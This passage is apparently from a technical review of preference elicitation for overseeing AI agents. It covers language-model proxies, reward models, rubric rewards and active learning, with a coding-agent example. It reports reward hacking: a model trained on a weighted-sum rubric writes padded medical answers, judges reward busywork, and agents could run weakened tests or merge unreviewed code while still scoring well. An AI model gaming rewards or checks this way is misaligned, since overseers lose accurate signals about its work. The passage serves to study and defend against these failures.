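| One bundle includes both T and M, the other doesn't | 44 | 41% |
| All others | 69 | 100% |

A model trained on these answers would learn the proxy's valuation, because it fits the answers better than the true valuation does. The model would recommend TU instead of TRM and rank doing nothing above TRM. Asking the proxy more questions would only make the model more certain of these rankings.

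Even if errors are spread evenly, 51% is far too low in practice. The researchers replaced the language model with a simulated one that made independent mistakes at a fixed rate:

| Accuracy of each answer | Value of the schedule (form alone = 100) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 |
| 65% | 118.0 |
| 60% | 104.3 |
| 55% | 85.8 |

At 55%, students would have done better without the proxy. The theorem describes the best possible fit to the answers, and a network trained on 300 noisy answers may not find that fit.

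The table also suggests that a real proxy's mistakes do more damage than independent ones. The language model was right 72% of the time, but its students reached only 119, about what independent errors would give at 65% accuracy. Clustered mistakes would produce such a gap, but the margins of error overlap slightly, so this evidence is tentative.

### Proxies that guess the missing values

Huang and colleagues built proxies for the auction described earlier, in which each proxy keeps a list of bundles and corrects it when its bidder objects to a provisional result. They compared four designs by how many times a proxy consulted its bidder before the auction reached 75% of the highest possible total value.

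| Proxy | How it works | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Follows the fixed procedure for learning a list | 10 |
| First drop-in | A language model decides whether to ask a value query, ask a demand query or accept | About 10 |
| Second drop-in | Also guesses the value of every bundle it hasn't asked about | 4 |
| Plus-questions | Also begins with one open question | 2 |

The last design therefore needed a fifth as many consultations as the classical one. Letting a language model choose the queries saved almost no consultations by itself. The savings came from having the model guess values and from the open question, which gave it more to base its guesses on.

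Guessing makes it harder to learn the exact valuation. A hybrid proxy used guesses for the first ten rounds, then switched to the classical procedure and shrank the old guesses by 5% each round. It approximated the bidder's values much sooner than the classical proxy, but needed about ten more interactions to learn them exactly.

The second drop-in proxy multiplies each guess by 0.75 before reporting it. A guess that is too high can push up prices or make the bidder pay more than a bundle is worth. The discount prevents overstatement as long as the guess is no more than a third above the bundle's value. For example, if a bundle is worth $6 and the model guesses $8, the proxy reports $6.

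The same discount would be dangerous for an overseer, because multiplying a negative value by 0.75 makes the harm look smaller. A proxy that correctly guessed −6 for M would report −4.5. Subtracting a fixed margin, such as 2 points, would be cautious for both good and bad bundles.

### The people in these tests are simulated

Both studies used language models in place of people. In the course study, Llama 3.1, a small open model, wrote the students' descriptions. Its prompt listed each student's numerical values, sorted into tiers, and every complement and substitute, with instructions to describe all of these relationships and "leave nothing out". Real students are unlikely to be so thorough, since the median student in the Wharton experiment entered no interactions. The researchers report that the method still worked with shorter descriptions, which a model also wrote.

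Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as both the proxy and the bidder. They created 27 bidders for auctions of six items, such as jams or electric scooters. Each bidder's hidden description included dollar values for some bundles and a way of working out the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash, another company's model, produced broadly similar values from the same descriptions. This shows that two models can derive similar values from a text, but not that its author would agree with those values. Huang and colleagues leave tests with human bidders to future work.

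*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real test. The three tasks were choosing a flight (in two versions), buying headphones, and picking one of 4,938 possible exam timetables for a university. For each task, someone with experience of it wrote down their priorities and then ranked a selection of the options. A language model received the written priorities but not the ranking, and had to find an option the person would rank highly.

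In one method, the model sets a weight for each numerical attribute, looks at the option that scores highest, and revises the weights. In the other, it picks a winner from each of 24 random batches of 32 options and then chooses among the winners. Both methods generally did better than picking at random, averaging the attributes, or giving the model all the options at once.

The weights worked less well when the person had firm limits, such as a maximum price. When Jovine and colleagues removed such limits from the headphone description, the weights worked much better, while the tournament did about equally well with both versions. But the tournament will usually miss the best exam timetable, because its batches have only about a 14% chance of including any particular one.

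Four other people also read each description and looked for the best option. Some chose very well, but many of their top choices weren't on the author's ranked list. So the descriptions left many of the author's preferences unstated, and a better model could not have recovered them from the text. With one author per task and only four other readers, the study can't show how often this happens.

Simulated people can also react differently from real ones. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compares five models with human data on when people rely on a chatbot's answer and when they look it up. After a confidently worded answer, people's reliance differed by 1 percentage point between mathematics and philosophy questions. For the models, this difference ranged from −9 to +74 points. A method that works on simulated users may therefore depend on habits that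 real users don't have.

### Interviewers with a separate preference model

An interviewer avoids some of these problems because the person answers every question. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divide the work between a language model and a statistical model. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read:

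1. GPT-4 lists ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The statistical model assigns a range of possible weights to each feature, with wider ranges for those ranked higher.
3. It considers comparisons between two imaginary articles with two features each (there are 990 such pairs) and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
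4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles.
5. The person answers, and the statistical model updates the weights.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on real people, with about 40 in each version of the experiment. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of New York Times articles. The full system's predictions of these choices improved more than those of any alternative.

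When GPT-4 made the predictions from the same questions and answers, they were worse, so keeping track of the weights explicitly helped. GPT-4's own comparison questions also worked less well than those the statistical model selected. One person who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions felt that the chatbot ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". But people who saw the comparisons as lists of features, without GPT-4's wording, became confused and gave much less useful answers.

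Participants also ranked the ten features directly, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. This is a reason for caution about proxies that rely on a written description, because such a description is often just a list of what someone thinks is important. A list like that doesn't show how much of one thing the person would give up for another.

OPEN adds up weighted features, but it can still represent an interaction between behaviours if one of the features describes it. In the coding example, suppose merging is worth +1 and "merging without a test run" is a separate feature worth −7. M alone is then worth 1 − 7 = −6, and merging after a test run adds 1, just as in the original table. OPEN can represent this interaction between T and M only if the language model includes the feature from the start, because it can't add features once the questions have begun.

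*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation in a system for choosing investment portfolios. The system can add new considerations during the conversation if they correspond to measurable properties of the portfolios. It also asks more kinds of questions, so a person can compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, write freely, or state a rule. Hard rules exclude portfolios, while soft rules only lower their scores. For the coding agent, the hard rule "never merge without running the tests" would exclude the bundles M, RM, MU and RMU, leaving 12.

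Before the conversation starts, GUIDE uses a national survey of investors to estimate what people similar to the user tend to want. A developer can read, edit or reject each rule the system derives from the survey.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios, with 50 runs for each investor. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five, it was 0.038, more than 90% below OPEN's. A version that could ask only for comparisons, but had the same survey data and could also add considerations, started at 0.279. GUIDE's early lead therefore came from the survey data and the added considerations, and the extra question types contributed little.

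For two of the investors, the full version's regret reached a minimum early and then fluctuated, and the comparison-only version ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that some later questions disturbed a model that already fitted well. All five investors had additive preferences, so the results don't show whether GUIDE can discover interactions. The investors were also simulated, and GUIDE's advantage over OPEN hasn't been tested on human participants like those Handa and colleagues recruited.

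### Training a model to ask

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask better questions without using a separate preference model. They started with complete profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each piece, a larger model wrote a question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model to ask that question when given the incomplete profile. In conversation, the trained model asks first about topics such as genre, then about directors or special effects.

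The researchers compared the reconstructed profile with the original after up to ten questions to a simulated viewer. Training raised the score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, from 0.40 to 0.68. This score doesn't measure whether the viewer would get a better film, and one missing word could matter more than ten correct ones. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household task, a trained questioner did worse than the value-based assistant.

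Starting with general questions could also mislead an overseer. "How do you feel about merging without review?" is general, but the answer depends on what else the coding agent will do. An interviewer trained on films would be unlikely to learn about such dependencies, since liking comedies rarely depends on whether a film also has good special effects.

### What could go wrong in oversight

**Typical preferences in place of the overseer's.** When a description leaves something out, a proxy has to fill the gap from general knowledge. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews research on models that imitate people. The results are mixed, but several studies find that models exaggerate stereotypes, understate how much people differ, and give answers close to the median. A proxy that gives such answers is a poor substitute for an overseer with unusual responsibilities, such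 as protecting medical records.

Suppose the overseer's description leaves out how bad an unreviewed merge is. The proxy assigns M a value of −1, because many developers merge without review, when the true value is −6. The proxy still recommends TRM, so nobody notices the mistake. Then the test suite breaks, and the agent has to choose a bundle without T. The proxy values RM at 3 and R at 1, so it recommends RM. But RM is worth −2 to the overseer, so the agent's unreviewed, untested merge leaves the overseer 3 points worse off than the rollback script alone would have.

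All 300 of the proxy's answers in the course study were based on one paragraph, so they contained no information about the student beyond that paragraph and the model's own assumptions. More answers help the system predict the proxy's choices, and the ten networks' predictions will converge, but the proxy's errors about the student won't average out. The convergence therefore doesn't show that the student would make the same choices as the proxy.

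If the proxy and the agent are built on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. For instance, both might wrongly assume that a rollback script can restore deleted data. Suppose the agent overlooks a danger in 10% of risky changes and the proxy also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the danger in only 1% of risky changes. If they miss the same dangers, that figure rises to 10% and the proxy adds no protection.

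The studies of proxies didn't measure how often this happens. Using a model from a different company may help, but the agreement between GPT-4o mini and Gemini in Huang and colleagues' test suggests that different models can fill gaps in similar ways. Some of that agreement probably came from the dollar values in the descriptions.

Claude Code's permission classifier already works much like a proxy, since it decides whether the user's words authorise an action. In most of its misses, it detected the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. A proxy can therefore detect a risk and still be wrong about whether the overseer accepts it.

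### Checking a proxy against the person

The most direct way to check a proxy is to give it and the overseer the same held-out questions. The overseer should answer first, because seeing the proxy's answers might influence theirs. A small test leaves the proxy's accuracy uncertain. If the proxy matches the overseer on 18 of 20 comparisons, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even if it matches on 30 of 30, its true error rate could be nearly 10%.

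Random questions alone can also hide a cluster of mistakes. The proxy that overlooked the TM term was right 77% of the time overall, but did worse than chance on questions about merging after a test run. The questioner should therefore test each risky behaviour separately and ask about it in several combinations. If the proxy fails on one group of questions, the overseer can add a sentence to the description, and the questioner can retest the proxy with new questions.

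A second check is to pass a question to the overseer when the proxy's answer is uncertain. The threshold should depend on how many points a mistake would lose. Suppose the proxy assigns a 95% probability to the overseer accepting an unreviewed upgrade (MU), but accepting it would lose 11 points if the proxy is wrong. The expected loss is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 points. If ten minutes of the overseer's time are worth one point, a one-minute question takes time worth 0.1 points, so the overseer should answer it. If the proxy assigns only a 70% probability to one of two bundles being better, but they differ by 0.2 points, the expected loss is 0.06 points and the question isn't worth asking.

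This works only if the proxy's confidence is accurate, and a proxy that shares the agent's blind spots may be confidently wrong. The overseer should therefore answer questions about high-stakes bundles directly, however confident the proxy is. Someone has to pick these bundles based on how much harm they could do, without relying on the proxy's values.

For the coding agent, merging without review is the obvious candidate. Eight of the 16 bundles include it, but only four terms in the pairwise model involve it: M, TM, RM and MU. Once the values of T, R and U are known, four value queries to the overseer are enough to determine these terms, and the proxy can supply the others. With twenty behaviours, each dangerous one would take 20 queries to the overseer. The overseer should also value the bundle that the agent is going to carry out, since either the pairwise model or the proxy's answers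 could be wrong.

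## Training a model on judgements of whole bundles

A developer can use the overseer's answers to pick a bundle for one kind of task, and also to train the agent so that it tends to choose good bundles in situations nobody asked about. Developers usually do this by fitting a valuation, called a reward model, to the overseer's comparisons, then adjusting the agent until its behaviour scores highly.

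### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers one bundle to another:

P(A over B) = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B))

This is the logistic model described earlier, with τ set to 1. The developer looks for the valuation that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

Surprising answers drive most of the fitting, as in Defresne and colleagues' update rule.

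*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on differences in reward. It also proves that adding the same amount to every option's reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the rewards have no fixed zero. If the overseer compares only TRM, TU and TR with each other, the answers can't show whether any of them is better than doing nothing, so some comparisons should include the empty bundle.

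### Adding up the steps

An agent carries out a bundle one step at a time, and the whole sequence of actions and results is a trajectory. The method of training on comparisons of trajectories goes back to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. As Milani, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (2025), that approach gives each step a reward and treats a trajectory as worth the sum:

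v(trajectory) = Σ r(s, a), over every step

Here a is the action the agent takes in state s. Later work trained language models in a similar way, on comparisons between two complete answers to the same request.

Whether the sum loses complementarity depends on what the state contains. If the state is just the current contents of the code, a merge gets the same reward with or without a test run, because running the tests doesn't change the code. The reward model then can't represent the 7 points that T and M are worth together.

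If the state also lists the agent's past actions, the reward for a step can be the value it adds to what the agent has already done:

r(s, a) = v(s with a) − v(s)

For the order T, R, M, the rewards are 2, 0 and 4. For M, T, R, they are −6, 9 and 3. Both add up to 6, the value of TRM, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. A sum of steps can therefore represent any valuation of bundles, as long as the state records which behaviours came before. If the state also records their order, the sum can represent preferences about order, which the overseer's table leaves out. For example, the overseer might value M then T less than T then M, because tests run after a merge can't keep faulty code out.

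Agents built on language models usually have such a record. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, defines the agent's next action as depending on the request and on every earlier action and tool response. A reward model that reads the same transcript can take interactions into account, but the way developers combine its scores still matters:

| System | How it scores a trajectory | Effect of one bad step |
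|---|---|---|
| *ASTRA* (2026) | On several measures, judges each round in the light of earlier ones, then averages | Small if there are many rounds |
| *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) | 0.1 × format + 0.9 × final answer | None, if the format and the answer are still right |
| *AdaReasoner* (2026) | Format × (tool use + final answer, each weighted) | A format error in any round makes the total zero |

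If a score is an average over 20 rounds, one merge that wipes a customer's data lowers it by at most 5% of its range. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them avoids this, although *AdaReasoner* uses multiplication only for formatting.

A comparison of whole trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many different step rewards fit the same preferences between clips. It therefore asks people to record reasons for their choices, and trains the reward model to predict those reasons too. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use tools. A reward given only at the end can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one, but it can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within a trajectory.

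Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the agent on the comparisons themselves, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β·[log π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

π is the probability that the agent produces the trajectory, π₀ is the same probability for a fixed copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training makes the chosen trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how closely the agent stays to its starting point. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies this to whole tool-using trajectories, where nobody needs to define a reward for each step, but concedes that the supervision remains coarse.

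### How well models judge whole trajectories

Few overseers could read thousands of transcripts, so developers often have a model judge them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 1,171 pairs of trajectories, each pair sharing the same task and tools, and had 21 models choose the better trajectory. In some pairs, the worse trajectory was a small edit of a good one, so a judge couldn't pick it out by length or style.

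Three language models scored the trajectories to produce the reference labels, and separate checks removed doubtful pairs. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). For four of the judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs each got right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Average | Hard planning over several turns | Safety refusals |
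|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.2 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.1 | 47.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 45.8 | 84.8 |

No judge did better on average than Qwen-Plus. The judge that was best at recognising proper refusals did worse than chance on hard planning. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but above 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. Most of the judges date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

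Judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long, helpful trajectory, which was the most worrying mistake for an overseer. They also tended to reward unnecessary tool calls and pointless repeats of a failed command. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to do a lot of visible work before merging code without review.

The figures are similar for robot trajectories. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), ten models ordered pairs of trajectories correctly 61% to 82% of the time. Models whose rewards changed less when someone reworded the task generally ranked the trajectories better. A developer can test for this sensitivity to wording without labels from the overseer, by scoring the same trajectory under several descriptions of the task.

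### Rubrics as bundles of criteria

A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria. Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks without a single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Like additive scores for behaviours, this ignores interactions between the items being scored. In implicit aggregation, the judge model takes in the whole rubric and gives one overall score, which can account for interactions.

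*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how training on the weighted sum can affect a model's answers. It trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions and scored the answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table compares results for several rewards built from the same medical rubrics, each averaged over three runs.

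| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When trained on the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote over 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Before training, the researchers had edited sample answers to see how the reward changed. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

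In an all-or-nothing group, a criterion counts only if all the others in its group hold. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of the other two 10% of the time. Improving on the third then adds only 3% as much to the reward as it would if the criteria were scored separately and summed. If the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 2.4 times as much as it would under the sum. Training therefore favours completing a group over meeting criteria scattered across groups. A version with partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), so the all-or-nothing rule wasn't essential.

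The rewritten groups also have failure clauses, which void a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. But no version scored close to the untrained model on appropriateness. Rewards still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the total. The model trained on rewritten groups wrote about three times as much as the untrained one. A language model gave all these scores, and no clinicians assessed the trained models' answers.

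With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria or scoring them together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for rewritten groups.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same, changed only how it weighted and combined them, and found no consistent improvement. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper used rubrics to evaluate existing answers, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used them for training. A loophole in a formula may hardly matter for ordinary answers but still ruin a model, because hundreds of training steps can teach the model to exploit it.

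Developers can also keep a separate verdict on each criterion and add rules for combining the verdicts. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a graph of which criteria depend on which and uses it to adjust each score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria essential. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

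Dropping the reward to zero when an essential behaviour is missing isn't enough if the overseer can value bundles negatively. If running the tests were essential for the coding agent, M, RM, MU and RMU would all score 0, the same as the empty bundle. But the overseer values them at −6, −2, −11 and −7, so their rewards should be negative.

Joint scoring also has drawbacks, because one overall score hides how an answer did on each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that separate verdicts on each criterion determine which of two answers scores higher, but a preference between the answers doesn't show which criteria each one met. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that when one verdict covers K equally weighted criteria, the signal about any one of them is proportional to 1/K², so with ten criteria it is a hundredth as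 strong as with one.

Coarse scores also produce ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single group, all the answers in about two-thirds of the sampled batches received the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from those batches. Graded scores for each criterion avoid most ties but can distort the weights, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains. If a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first counts four times as much even if their weights are equal. Small groups of criteria that interact are a reasonable compromise. For the coding agent, the tests, rollback script and merge would form one group.

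### Choosing which comparisons to label

Active reward learning chooses the comparisons that should teach the reward model most, instead of picking them at random. How many labels this saves depends on what the model has to learn. It saved many in the heart-transplant simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, where the model had to learn only six weights, but the savings are much less certain for language models.

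*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps producing new answers and a judge labels pairs of them. The active method selected the requests on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers that the model itself scored furthest apart. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges ranging from weak to strong, using this method instead of random selection made almost no difference to how often the judge preferred the trained model. Both methods used the same number of labels, but each round of the active method took about 20 times as long.

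Active choice did help when training was unstable. With one of the judges, random choice lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points on average because some runs collapsed, while active choice left accuracy unchanged. Oh and colleagues tried only one active method, and their labels came from models. Computing time matters less if it saves an overseer's time, but active choice can save that time only if it reduces the number of labels needed.

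Other studies find gains for some methods and none for others:

| Study | Better than random | No better than random |
|---|---|---|
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) | Uncertainty from an ensemble of models and from two other methods | Uncertainty from dropout, and the study's own method |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) | Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality | Earlier dueling-bandit methods, which did worse |
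| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) | Selecting 256,000 reasoning examples from over a million | – |

Active choice of queries depends on knowing where the reward model is uncertain, so a poor estimate of uncertainty can remove the whole advantage. The aim of the selection method also matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that the bandit methods identified good answers, as intended, but paired them with each other, so the differences were too small to learn from.

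The two aims conflict for the coding agent too. Comparing TRM with TU helps choose between the best bundles, but the overseer picks the better one only 73% of the time. Comparing TRM with MU wouldn't help with that choice, but it gives an almost certain answer about what the agent should avoid. Favouring large gaps doesn't always help much, though, since Oh and colleagues' method also did so and gained little.

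### Preferences over whole policies

A policy determines what an agent does in every situation, so it is a much larger bundle than the behaviours in one task. Some of its qualities belong only to the policy as a whole. Milani and colleagues point out that fairness is usually an average over everything a policy does, and that a limit on a policy's total size can't be divided into limits on its parts.

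Their algorithm, PASTEL, looks for a policy that a person can both understand and approve of. Each policy is a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. PASTEL describes each tree by four features, such as its performance, its depth and its number of branches' end points, and assumes that the user values a weighted sum of them. It then repeats this cycle:

1. Remove every tree that another tree matches or beats on all features.
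2. Pick two of the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
3. Update several separate estimates of the user's weights.
4. Breed new trees that score well under each estimate, by swapping branches between trees and making random changes.

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on simulated users with 35 sets of weights, in a pole-balancing task and a simple driving task. The score is 1 for the best tree they could find for a user and 0 for the worst.

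| Version | Driving (40 questions) | Balancing (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Random questions | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then new trees | 0.716 | 0.986 |

Choosing questions cleverly made almost no difference. Asking about newly bred trees made a large difference in the driving task, because the first trees included few good ones and the system could learn little from comparing them about what the user would want from better trees. In the balancing task, the first trees were varied enough without new ones.

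Zilberstein and colleagues applied a similar idea to heart transplants. Earlier researchers had often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems, such as years of life gained and deaths on the waiting list, and used an algorithm to work out whom to prioritise.

The questioning starts with a cutting-plane phase. Each comparison cuts through the middle of the region of weights that fit the answers so far, so either answer removes a large part of it. This works quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise. The sieving phase then draws a random sample from a long list of candidates, and the person sorts the sample through comparisons. The resulting order rules out other candidates without further questions, removing on average at least half the list each round.

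Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding d weights to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons. For example, with six weights that add up to a fixed total and an error of 0.05, there are roughly 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sets of weights to tell apart. Each answer is "A", "B" or "too close to call", so it can at best cut the number of possible sets to a third. Narrowing them down to one therefore takes about 14 answers at best, and the 26 participants needed about 40 on average. The proven upper limit on the number of comparisons their method needs grows faster, roughly with d² and the square of log(1/ε).

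They averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result. The table shows how the policy performed in a simulation based on real transplant records from April to December 2019.

| | Current US policy | Maximise life years | Trained on preferences | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
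| Miles travelled per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Share of best possible value | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

A policy that simply maximises life years already reaches 92%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the participants' preferences. Those preferences added three points, mainly through fairer access. The final row measures success by the participants' own average weights, and the participants came from academic communities, so it doesn't show that patients or surgeons would prefer the new policy.

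A weighted sum seems to have been adequate for these six goals. Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, and no language model given those explanations predicted their later answers better than the weighted sum did. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of the answers correctly and the best language model 79.2%, a difference of only four answers out of 130. An overseer of the coding agent would need the pairwise model. It is also a weighted sum, but it has ten terms for four behaviours and 210 for twenty. Some of its weights are negative, while the transplant method assumes that none are.

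### When training finds the overestimated bundle

A trained agent looks for whatever scores highest, and a high score can come from real value or from an error in the learned valuation. Picking the top score therefore favours overestimates. If 16 bundles are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 1.8 points too high on average. With a million bundles, it will be about 4.9 points too high, even though the individual estimates are just as accurate.

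Errors are usually largest where nobody has asked. Suppose none of the overseer's comparisons included a bundle with both M and U, so the reward model has left their pair term at 0 instead of −4. It has learned all the other terms correctly:

| Bundle | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| TRMU | 9 | 5 |
| TRM | 6 | 6 |
| TMU | 6 | 2 |
| TU | 5 | 5 |

Training now pushes the agent towards TRMU. The reward model would still pass a test on the old comparisons because none of them involved the faulty term.

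The usual sign of this problem is a learned score that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of training with the weighted sum, and ended at 23.8. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern with a weak judge. Trained models often beat the original in over 90% of the judge's comparisons, although some of those models had lost more than 10 points on standard tests.

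**Fresh queries.** The most direct remedy is to ask the overseer about the bundles that the trained agent produces. In the example, one comparison of TRMU with TRM is enough. The overseer prefers TRM, so the MU term must be below −3, and the learned value of TRMU falls below 6. The developer then retrains the agent, looks at its new behaviour, and asks again. PASTEL's driving task shows how much it can matter to keep asking as new candidates appear.

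New questions don't help if the same faulty judge answers them. Oh and colleagues' judge labelled new answers throughout training, and the models still collapsed. At least some of the answers should therefore come from the overseer, who should see the full transcript as well as a list of behaviours. For instance, an agent could learn to run a test suite with the slow tests switched off, and a reward model that only checks whether T took place would give it full reward.

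**Penalties for uncertainty.** The developer can also lower the score of bundles that the reward model knows little about:

score(S) = estimated v(S) − λ × uncertainty about v(S)

Suppose the MU term could be anything from −5 to 5. TRMU is then worth an estimated 9, give or take 5, while TRM is certain to be worth 6. With any λ above 0.6, the penalty makes TRM the better choice. If the MU term were really 0, choosing TRM would lose 3 points, so it is best to apply the penalty only until the overseer has answered.

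Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work showing that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors but don't eliminate it. If none of the models was trained on M and U together, they may all leave the term near 0 and agree on the wrong value.

Another common penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, whether or not the reward model is uncertain. In the medical experiments, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the model from learning, leaving it close to the untrained model on both measures. An overseer would then get an agent that avoids TRMU only because it has hardly changed, and so hasn't learned to choose TRM either.
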